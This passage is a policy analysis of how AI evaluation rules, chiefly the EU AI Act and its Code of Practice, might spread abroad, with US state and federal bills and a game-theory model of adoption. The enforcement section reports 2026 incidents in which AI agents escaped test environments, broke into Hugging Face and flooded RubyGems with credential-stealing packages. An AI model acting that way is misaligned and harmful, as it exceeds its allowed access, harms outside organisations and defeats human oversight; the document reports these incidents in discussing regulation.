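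A refusal to allow the sale has the least effect abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act's outright bans to have little effect on products in other countries, because companies would stop offering the banned product in Europe and leave it unchanged elsewhere. They allowed for exceptions where a company could adjust the product to escape the ban, or where the ban changed opinion elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to a failed evaluation. People in other countries may get a repaired model if the regulator tells the developer what to fix and lets it try again, but they will probably get the dangerous one if the regulator only refuses approval.

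Requirements about a company's internal procedures should spread to other markets more easily, since most of the expense comes at the start. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study for the Commission which estimated that a quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. A developer that has built a testing team for one market can use it on every model it makes. Human monitoring of customers is less likely to spread because its cost grows with the number of people monitored.

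### Two forecasts from 2022 and a later objection

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. The AI Act was still a draft that dealt mostly with particular uses of AI. They tentatively concluded that companies would apply parts of it worldwide, and thought this most likely for medical devices, some tools for managing workers and some general-purpose models. They considered it unlikely for credit scoring and government uses, where suppliers tend to be national or regional.

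Their forecast for general-purpose models depended partly on whether the law would impose duties specific to such models. The original draft had none, although a French proposal of May 2022 would have added some. Much also depended on whether a developer could comply by adjusting a finished model, which would make a separate version cheap. A developer could also escape some duties by forbidding high-risk uses, as OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 already did for decisions about credit and employment. Developers have less room to do this under an evaluation rule for dangerous abilities, because forbidding bioweapons work in a contract does not change what the model can do.

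Alex Engler expected a more limited effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He agreed that makers of regulated products such as medical devices and industrial machinery would often follow European rules everywhere, but he expected foreign companies and governments to influence the technical standards behind those rules. For other software, he distinguished between platforms and local systems. LinkedIn would find it hard to follow different rules in different places because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users. But a firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the EU's rules for European clients and skip the expensive parts elsewhere, since code, he wrote, is "far more flexible" than a conveyor belt.

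The two forecasts are more similar than their titles suggest. In the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung debate with Engler that November, Anderljung wondered whether they agreed on everything and differed only in how they summarised it.

A frontier model resembles both of Engler's examples. Like a platform, it serves customers everywhere, using one very expensive set of parameters. But the filters and account restrictions around it are ordinary code that the developer can vary by country. His distinction therefore suggests that an evaluation rule will change models worldwide when the remedy requires retraining, and much less reliably when a filter is enough.

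Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, raised a more basic objection, that AI is unlike the digital technologies that had shown the Brussels effect. Privacy law dealt with fairly well-understood harms, but the risks of AI are deeply uncertain. Governments are therefore likely to try different approaches and borrow from one another instead of following a single leader. Companies may also welcome regulation as a way to earn customers' trust, and the AI market may not become concentrated in a few giant firms the way most of the internet economy has. Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* also predicted that the EU's influence would be limited.

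The point about trust seems to work against Crum's conclusion. If customers elsewhere value a tested model, G falls and complying worldwide becomes more attractive. The point about uncertainty is stronger, particularly for evaluations, because governments that do not know which abilities are dangerous will probably write different tests.

Few companies make frontier models, but thousands build products on them, so whether the market is concentrated depends on which group the rule regulates. If the law makes the local firm that sells the final product responsible, that firm can add a filter for its own customers, and the developer may change nothing. One decision by the developer can affect everyone who builds on the model if the law holds the developer responsible instead. Crum's objection is therefore a good reason to regulate the developer, wherever the law can reach that company. The objection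 is much stronger against rules for open-weight models, which anyone can adapt.

### What companies have held back from Europe

Several large companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU since 2023. Their stated reasons mostly concerned data protection or competition law.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the Italian data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI maintained that it complied with the law. It restored access on 28 April, adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data for training. The same week, it gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training, though it is not clear whether the Italian order prompted that change.

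Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June the Irish data protection regulator said Google had postponed the EU launch because the regulator had not yet received the information it needed about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July and said it had consulted regulators and experts first.

Apple announced on 21 June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from EU customers that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and said that having to make its products work with rivals' products could compromise users' privacy and security. The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones at the end of March 2025.

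Meta's decision came closest to a permanent split. In July 2024 it said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's concern was how data protection law applied to training on Europeans' data, rather than the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, where data protection law was nearly identical, because it saw less uncertainty there. When it published the models that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still get Meta's text-only models. The multimodal models were open-weight, so the exclusion was a legal condition that a determined user could ignore.

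In all four cases, the company kept selling elsewhere what it held back from Europe. Two of the products reached Europe within about five months of their launch elsewhere, and ChatGPT returned to Italy within about five months of its withdrawal. This fits the comparison: companies will hold back a product from the EU for a while, but the market is too valuable to abandon for long. The Meta case also suggests that uncertainty about how a regulator will apply a law can matter as much as how strict the law's text is. A legislature could reduce that uncertainty in an evaluation rule by publishing the tests, the threshold and a deadline for the regulator's answer.

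None of these companies was avoiding a test for dangerous abilities, so the cases are weak evidence about how developers would respond to one. The companies' stated reasons are also somewhat suspect, because blaming regulation for a delay puts pressure on the regulator. Apple had a commercial interest in resisting a law that helped its competitors.

The cases also leave out rules that companies quietly applied everywhere, which attract less attention than a missing product. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reported in 2026 on a sample of almost 3,000 companies from around the world. Nearly half of those that cited the AI Act in their public disclosures were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. Citing a law does not show that a company has changed its products, and the article noted that some firms had responded to earlier EU rules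 by making Europe-only versions.

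## What the EU's rules for general-purpose models have changed outside Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is much more like an evaluation rule than the privacy and competition laws that kept some products out of Europe. Its chapter on general-purpose models requires developers anywhere to test their most powerful models for serious dangers if they want to sell them in the EU. The Act is the fullest test so far of whether a rule for selling in one large market changes models elsewhere. By December 2026 it had changed what developers report to a regulator, but there was little evidence that it had changed the models people use outside Europe.

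### What the Act requires, and of whom

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is roughly whoever develops a model and offers it under its own name, whether paid or free. OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepSeek in Hangzhou therefore have the same duties as Mistral in Paris.

The duty to evaluate applies only to models with "systemic risk", which is the risk that the most capable models could do widespread and serious damage to health, safety, security or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten million billion billion. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer above this threshold can argue that its model does not present such risks. The Commission can also add models below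 the threshold. Developers that publish a model's weights are not exempt from these extra duties.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act does not require outside testers or a regulator's approval before sale. The Gradient Institute wanted a stricter rule for Australia, under which a developer would have had to demonstrate safety before selling a model.

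The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer that makes 15% of its sales in the EU, a 3% fine would equal a fifth of its annual EU revenue. The developer would probably pay that to stay in the EU. But if a small country copied the formula, the fine could exceed the developer's revenue there.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts any research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The Act's preamble extends this second exemption to research aimed at a product, so it covers most of what a commercial developer does before a launch. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

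### What a developer files under the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which dangers to test for or how much testing is enough. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill that gap. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only developers of models with systemic risk need the last one. For them the process goes roughly like this:

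1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold, or will cross it.
2. Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before launch, it completes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will find risks and what level of risk it will accept. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy.
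3. It tests the model for four kinds of danger: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. By the time of launch, it gives the AI Office a Model Report with the results and the reasons for its decision. In some cases it can file a short version first and the rest up to 15 working days later.
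5. After launch it keeps monitoring the model, updates the report and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

A signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market, or the signatory looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none. It could show that it looked by keeping a public call open for 20 working days. A signatory that found no evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to launch, but it can still launch.

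The developer also sets the acceptable level of risk for its models in its own framework. The AI Office can challenge a level it finds too lax, but it would have to do so for each developer separately, usually only weeks before launch.

A developer that does not sign the Code is still bound by the EU AI Act, and Article 55 requires it to show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying. The Commission has warned such developers to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can count on "increased trust", according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. The main benefit of signing is therefore an easier relationship with the regulator.

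### Who signed

By the time the duties took effect in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. So had Mistral and Aleph Alpha in Europe, Cohere in Canada, and more than a dozen smaller companies.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove separately that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. No leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories.

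The signatories included the three companies that now make the strongest public models. Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign, which matters most for open-weight models because those companies were the main ones publishing them. The Act still binds them in principle, but an EU regulator has little power over a developer that has no European office and gives its model away.

### The first months of enforcement

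The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Perugini, in *Europe’s regulatory double bind*, accepted that the standards for those rules were not ready, but also pointed to lobbying by technology companies and pressure from Washington. The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. On 2 August, the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

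The European Commission has strong formal powers to evaluate general-purpose models. Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), evaluators can demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the servers that run it. They can ask for more access than the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

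The Commission began by sending providers formal requests for information on 24 August, with an extra set of questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received requests (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission asked how they secured their models, whether they allowed independent external testing, and how they monitored models after release. In September a spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

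By then the Commission was focusing on the summer's accidents, in which models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of the two companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

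These are awkward first cases because the accidents happened during testing, which the Act largely exempts. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that the Act is product legislation, concerned mainly with placing things on the market, and that lawyers disagree about how it applies to a model still in testing.

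LawAI notes a view among some legal writers that partly reconciles the two positions: the duties apply throughout the development of any model its developer means to sell in the EU, but the Commission cannot enforce them until the launch. This view leaves out models that a developer never intends to sell. The European Commission's *General FAQ* narrows this gap a little by extending providers' duties to models used for internal processes essential to a product or service. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might qualify, but a research prototype probably would not.

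In the OpenAI case, as LawAI explained, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI put that model on sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thought Sol's involvement was the more natural trigger for a report to the AI Office, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

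The definition of a serious incident is another weak point. Legislators wrote it for AI products before they added the chapter on general-purpose models, and it covers death, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take property to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but do not bind companies or courts.

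OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but not one from May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report it. Soares said the Act required a report, but LawAI was less sure that the duty was clear. An investigation could at least settle that question, and other developers would then know what they have to report.

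### Can Europe judge the models itself?

A regulator that cannot check a developer's test results has to trust them. Perugini argues that the EU is in roughly this position because it writes rules for systems that companies build and assess elsewhere. By June 2026, the Commission had not formally adopted any of the technical standards it had ordered for the AI Act, and EU countries had designated few of the bodies meant to certify products. Perugini expects that Europe, without its own assessors, will fall back on test methods from the countries where the systems are built, mainly the United States.

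Most of his evidence concerns high-risk uses and the labelling of AI-generated content. Frontier models do not go through those certification bodies, since the AI Office examines them directly, but the same shortage affects them in another form. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) observed that qualified evaluators were few and that test methods were advancing faster than the standards needed to compare results. Under the Code, the shortage directly reduces independent testing, because a developer that cannot find an evaluator can launch without one.

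The Commission's independence rules may make recruitment even harder. When it appoints an outside expert, it considers any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible precaution, but the people best able to test frontier models are often those developers already pay to do it. Any evaluator who does work under the Code for OpenAI or Google becomes a less suitable choice for the Commission.

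The Commission has tried to build up its expertise. In June 2026 it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise on evaluation methods and systemic risks (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. But its members advise part-time, and the panel cannot replace a permanent testing staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers it needed but still lacked resources, technical expertise and political backing.

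Perugini concludes that Europe will regulate AI credibly only when it produces AI systems on a large scale, which seems too strong. The UK's AI Security Institute does useful tests on American companies' models because it has skilled staff and access to the models. The EU can pay for skilled staff, and it now has a legal right to access. Perugini's point is better read as a warning about budgets than as a reason for states that import AI to give up on evaluating it.

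### What changed outside Europe

Major AI developers were publishing safety frameworks before the Code came out in July 2025. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the spring of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks, and many of those companies had promised one at the Seoul summit. OpenAI had published a safety report with GPT-4 in 2023, and by late 2024 British and American government testers were examining some models before release. None of this can be an effect of the Code, although some companies may have acted partly because they expected regulation.

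Meta refused to sign the Code, but it had already published a framework in February 2025. A published framework therefore does not show that a company signed the Code.

xAI offers the best case for a real change. It released Grok 4 around the world on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. At the end of that month it signed the Code's safety chapter, and on 20 August it published both a risk management framework and a report on the model. Anyone could read them, in Texas as easily as in Germany. However, xAI had already promised a finished framework by May and missed its own deadline, and researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the Grok 4 launch. The Code probably added pressure, but there is no good way to say how much.

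Google made a smaller change that also fits the Code. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangers its framework covers, two months after the Code had listed manipulation as one of four dangers. Google presented this as a result of its own research. OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks in April 2025. If signing the Code makes OpenAI test for manipulation, that would be a clear effect of the Code, because the company had decided not to do so under its own framework.

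Some effects come from the EU rules themselves. Developers must now give a European regulator an unredacted framework, a report on each new model and notice of serious incidents, and the regulator can demand answers. People in other countries benefit only if the results lead the developer to change the model everywhere. Most of the reports are confidential, and signatories have to publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

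The Code's effect has also been harder to isolate since January 2026, when a California law, SB 53, began requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer that improves its framework now may be responding to SB 53.

Businesses that buy AI could spread the rules further. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 2 Scope*, guidance from a New Zealand government agency, told local companies that global firms would probably use the Act as a baseline, and that European and multinational customers would demand evidence of compliance. This is a forecast, and it concerns AI products more than frontier models. The Commission's own researchers conceded that "only implementation can answer empirical questions" about whether the Act works as intended. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) used that line to accuse the EU of legislating by hypothesis. The same accusation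 would apply to almost any new law, but the researchers were right that nobody could know the answer in April 2026, before enforcement had begun.

### Can the Code stand in for an American law?

Five days after the Commission published the Code, Corin Katzke and Dan Hendrycks wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* that frontier companies were very likely to comply, and that a similar law in the United States "may no longer be a priority for AI safety". If a company tests a model for Europe and sells the same model in America, Americans get much of the protection of such a law without Congress passing one. Campaigners could then focus on something the EU had not covered.

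They were right about the signatures, and partly right about what the EU rules would add. LawAI points out that SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. That law would often not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. The EU's AI Act also lets European regulators share such information with their American counterparts. But OpenAI also disclosed the incident publicly, so it is hard to know how much the European reporting duty added.

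The argument is weaker on what happens after a model does badly in an evaluation. If the Commission recalls a dangerous model, the recall applies only in the EU, and the developer can keep selling the model in the United States. Because the developers' offices and internal models are mostly in the United States, American legislators can also regulate activities there that the Commission struggles to reach. And Americans who rely on the Code depend on the EU's willingness to enforce it, while their own government is pressing the EU to regulate American companies less.

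Katzke and Hendrycks themselves observed that the Code formalised practices some companies already followed. That makes compliance more likely but also means the Code adds less. The Code may well have made a US law requiring safety frameworks and model reports less urgent. It did much less to reduce the need for a law that would let a government stop a dangerous model before release or inspect one in development.

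### Paperwork that other regulators can reuse

Christoph, a technology fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a different way for the EU to influence other countries. In his example, a frontier company preparing its first Model Report can write it for the AI Office alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also use. If the second option is cheaper than preparing a separate report for each country, companies will offer the same report everywhere, and governments that import AI will have a reason to accept it.

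For this to work, regulators have to know what a report contains. Christoph wants each one to include a standard summary giving:

- the version of the model that evaluators tested;
- how much access they had, from ordinary use up to full inspection of its internal workings;
- the methods they used to draw out its abilities;
- the statistical tests they applied;
- the dangers they looked for.

An Australian regulator could use the summary to decide whether the test results met its own threshold, without repeating the tests. Countries would therefore not need to agree on how safe a model has to be.

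The savings could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a complete file costs €1 million and five countries each want one. Five separate files would cost €5 million, but if the other four countries accepted the European file with €100,000 of additions each, the total would be €1.4 million. The saving matters most to small markets, because a developer may abandon them over even a modest evaluation cost.

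Unlike the influence Bradford described, this form does not require the developer to change its product. It is more modest, but also more plausible for frontier models, because documents are much easier to reuse than remedies. Christoph concedes that it best suits countries that import AI, and that countries trying to build AI industries may prefer to pay more for their own evaluators.

One drawback of a common format is that it makes weak evaluations as easy to export as strong ones. If the AI Office accepts poor tests, every regulator that relies on its files will be relying on those tests too. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the full Model Report goes to the AI Office under rules that protect trade secrets, and an Australian regulator has no right to see it. The regulator would have to ask the developer for a copy, and the developer has little reason to refuse if the report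 is favorable.

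## Why other governments copy the rule, wait or undercut it

An Australian regulator could use European test results even if Australia had no evaluation rule of its own, which gives Australia a reason to leave the expense of testing to Europe. A government considering a rule has to weigh the rule's cost against the safety it would add, and the country may get some of that safety anyway if another country acts.

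### A game with two governments

Suppose two governments each decide whether to adopt an evaluation rule. Each adoption makes both countries safer by 3 units, because when testers find faults, developers fix some of them for all their customers. If both adopt, each country gains 6 units. Only a country that adopts has to pay testers, wait longer for new models, and lose any business that goes elsewhere. These burdens may be smaller when both adopt, because the countries can share the work and developers cannot favour a country with no rule.

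The table shows three invented cases. If neither country adopts, both get 0.

| Case | Cost of adopting alone | Cost to each of adopting together | Result if only one adopts | Result for each if both adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | Adopter −2, other 3 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | Adopter −2, other 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | Adopter 1, other 3 | 5 |

A government gets 3 units of benefit from the other country's rule whatever it does itself, so it only has to compare the cost of its own rule with the 3 units that rule would add.

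In case A, each government needs assurance that the other will adopt a rule. Having no rule costs a government 3, adopting alone costs it 5, and adopting together costs it 1. If it puts the chance that the other will adopt at p, its expected cost of adopting is 5 − 4p, so it should adopt when p is above one half. A treaty could raise p enough, and perhaps a summit where governments announce their plans together could too.

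Going first can still make sense in case A. If the payoffs repeat every year for ten years, the leader loses 2 a year until the other country follows and gains 5 a year after that. The leader ends up better off than with no rule anywhere if the other country follows within seven years.

Assurance does not work in case B, where adopting costs a country 4 even if the other adopts too. Each government would get 2 if both adopted but 3 if only the other did, so each has a reason to break a promise to adopt. The two would still be better off adopting together than not adopting at all. Pressure, such as a trade restriction, can make adopting the better choice if it penalizes a country that stays out by more than 1.

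Case C needs neither, because a government does better by adopting a rule whatever the other government does. If a government in this position still has no rule, the reason must be something the game leaves out, such as inattention or lobbying by companies.

Competition for investment can make the first of these situations worse. Suppose 3 of the 5 units a lone adopter loses in case A are investment that moves to the other country. The other country then gets 6 by staying out (3 from safety and 3 from investment) but only 5 by joining. A government that would have followed now prefers to undercut the rule, and assurance is no longer enough to persuade it to join.

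The table also leaves out differences between countries. A host state's rule may protect more people abroad than an importing state's, but it also puts more industry at risk. One government can therefore have good reasons to act alone while another needs pressure to act.

### What testing costs

Published figures suggest that testing a frontier model costs little compared with building one. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), one of the bills now before Congress, applies its strictest duties to "very large" developers. These are companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years and taken in more than $5 billion in revenue.

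LawAI noted that an earlier draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. Over three years that comes to $300 million, or 3% of the minimum that one very large developer spends. If CAISI oversaw five such developers, its budget would be at most 0.6% of their combined spending. Some of that budget would go to supervising private auditors, which the draft also required CAISI to do.

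Paperwork costs even less. A company would pay at most about €544,000 over three years for a quality management system, according to an estimate made for the European Commission. That is less than 0.01% of $10 billion. The estimate was for makers of high-risk AI products, and a frontier developer would surely pay more, but even a hundred times as much would be less than 1% of $10 billion.

Delay could be more expensive. A developer that takes in $5 billion over three years earns about $140 million a month. If a country accounts for 2% of its sales, holding back a new model there for a month puts less than $3 million of revenue at risk, and most customers would keep using the old model. If the country accounts for half of its sales, the amount at risk is about $70 million. A slow regulator in a host state can therefore cost the developer much more than one in Australia.

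These figures are mostly costs to developers, whereas the game is about costs to countries. A government also has to pay its own staff and fight the companies that object. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that no country could afford to go first because of testing alone.

A rule that limited how fast developers could improve their models would be different, because a company or country that obeyed it alone could fall behind. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who would slow down only if their rivals did are in case A. The signatories did not say that safety tests put them in that position,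 and several of their employers already let governments test their models voluntarily.

### Do rules drive developers away?

Opponents of an evaluation rule often say that the first place to adopt one will lose its industry. In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so a developer could not escape it by moving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

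Wiener was right that a developer cannot escape a rule tied to sale by moving, because its customers do not move with it. The warning that developers will leave is more persuasive for rules on training or internal use, which a developer might escape by doing that work abroad if it could find enough computers there.

There is little direct evidence that AI safety rules have moved developers or investment in either direction. The companies that held products back from Europe kept their European offices open. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in Munich in 2025, after the AI Act had become law. But an office that serves German customers is weak evidence of where a company will train its next model, and nobody can count the laboratories that companies might have built in Europe under lighter rules. The laws are also too new for much to have happened yet.

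A country that imports its AI models has little frontier industry to lose. Australia has no model in Microsoft's top 200, so an Australian rule would not cause a frontier laboratory to move to Singapore. It might delay new models for local businesses, including start-ups that build on them. If the rule applies only to models on sale in Australia, it should not deter anyone from building a data centre there to serve customers elsewhere.

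This answer shows that the cost is low, but not that the benefit exceeds it. If developers confine their fixes to Australian accounts, and Australians mostly worry about attacks from abroad, the rule might add 1 unit of safety instead of 3, which would not justify a cost of 2. For a small country, how developers comply probably matters more than whether they leave.

South Korea, Britain and France have more reason than Australia to worry about investment, because they have some developers of their own and their governments want more.

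### Who has copied whom

By December 2026, several governments had passed or proposed laws that resemble one another closely enough to suggest copying. The table includes both kinds.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who evaluates or audits | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | The developer | Partly the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | The developer, which must disclose any outside evaluation | SB 1047, much reduced |
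| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | The developer, with the same disclosure | SB 53, after amendments |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | The developer, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, revised in late 2026 | Independent verification organisations | The state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill, late 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Current federal practice |
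| SAFE AI Act | Federal discussion draft, late 2026 | Government evaluators | No single law |

The American states are the clearest case of copying. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties in all of them. The developer has to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks, and reduce them. CSIS found much less agreement about which models and harms to cover. The EU covers more models than any of the American states and counts harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation. The state laws define catastrophe as a number of deaths, usually 50 or 100, or a billion dollars in damage.

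The first version of New York's RAISE Act required independent evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. On this point, both laws now require only that a developer disclose whether it used outside evaluators. CSIS concluded that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

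That pattern fits case C better than the others. States imposed low-cost duties without waiting for Congress and despite federal pressure. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and an executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month.

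But the cost of an evaluation cannot explain why legislators dropped the requirement. A company that can spend $10 billion on development can afford an outside tester. It may fear the result more than the cost, since a bad result could delay a launch or help someone who later sues the company.

Illinois then restored independent scrutiny with the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) described the law as modelled "in significant part" on the other two. Lawmakers estimated that the three states had roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Because developers sell the same models in those states as in the rest of the country, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) judged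 that the three laws had in effect created a national standard.

Illinois requires an audit, which is less than an independent evaluation, although CSIS counts it as one. The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the law and does not necessarily test the model. It might confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without assessing whether those tests were any good.

All three state laws also have a clause to help them fit with a later federal law. A state agency can recognise federal rules that are at least as strict, and developers can then comply with those instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explained that California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. In terms of the game, these clauses make it easier for governments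 to adopt rules together. A national legislature could write a similar clause for foreign rules.

Copying between American states is weaker evidence about whether countries will copy each other. Illinois shares a language, a legal tradition and a national market with California, and the same companies and campaigners lobby in both. Illinois companies also cannot lose Californian customers because of a tariff.

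### The three federal proposals

The federal bills borrowed from the states in turn. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate leading state-level" laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to nationwide standards. After seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed the provisions that would have overridden state law, according to an announcement carried by Capitol Releases.

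The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer, one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, to hire an auditor to check that it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer must also have a licensed independent verification organisation assess whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

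A verifier that is too lenient risks losing its licence. The government must revoke the licence if models the verifier has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. Verifiers must also show that they are independent of the AI industry, which is stricter than having no stake in the company they assess.

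The same text applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and lets officials raise that number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and there are now two stronger proposals as well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

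The bills differ most on who does the testing and what happens before release. Trahan's revised bill relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

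Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Such a rule could have covered the internal research models involved in the summer's break-ins. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. The bill's three House sponsors, including one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and the draft text about two weeks later.

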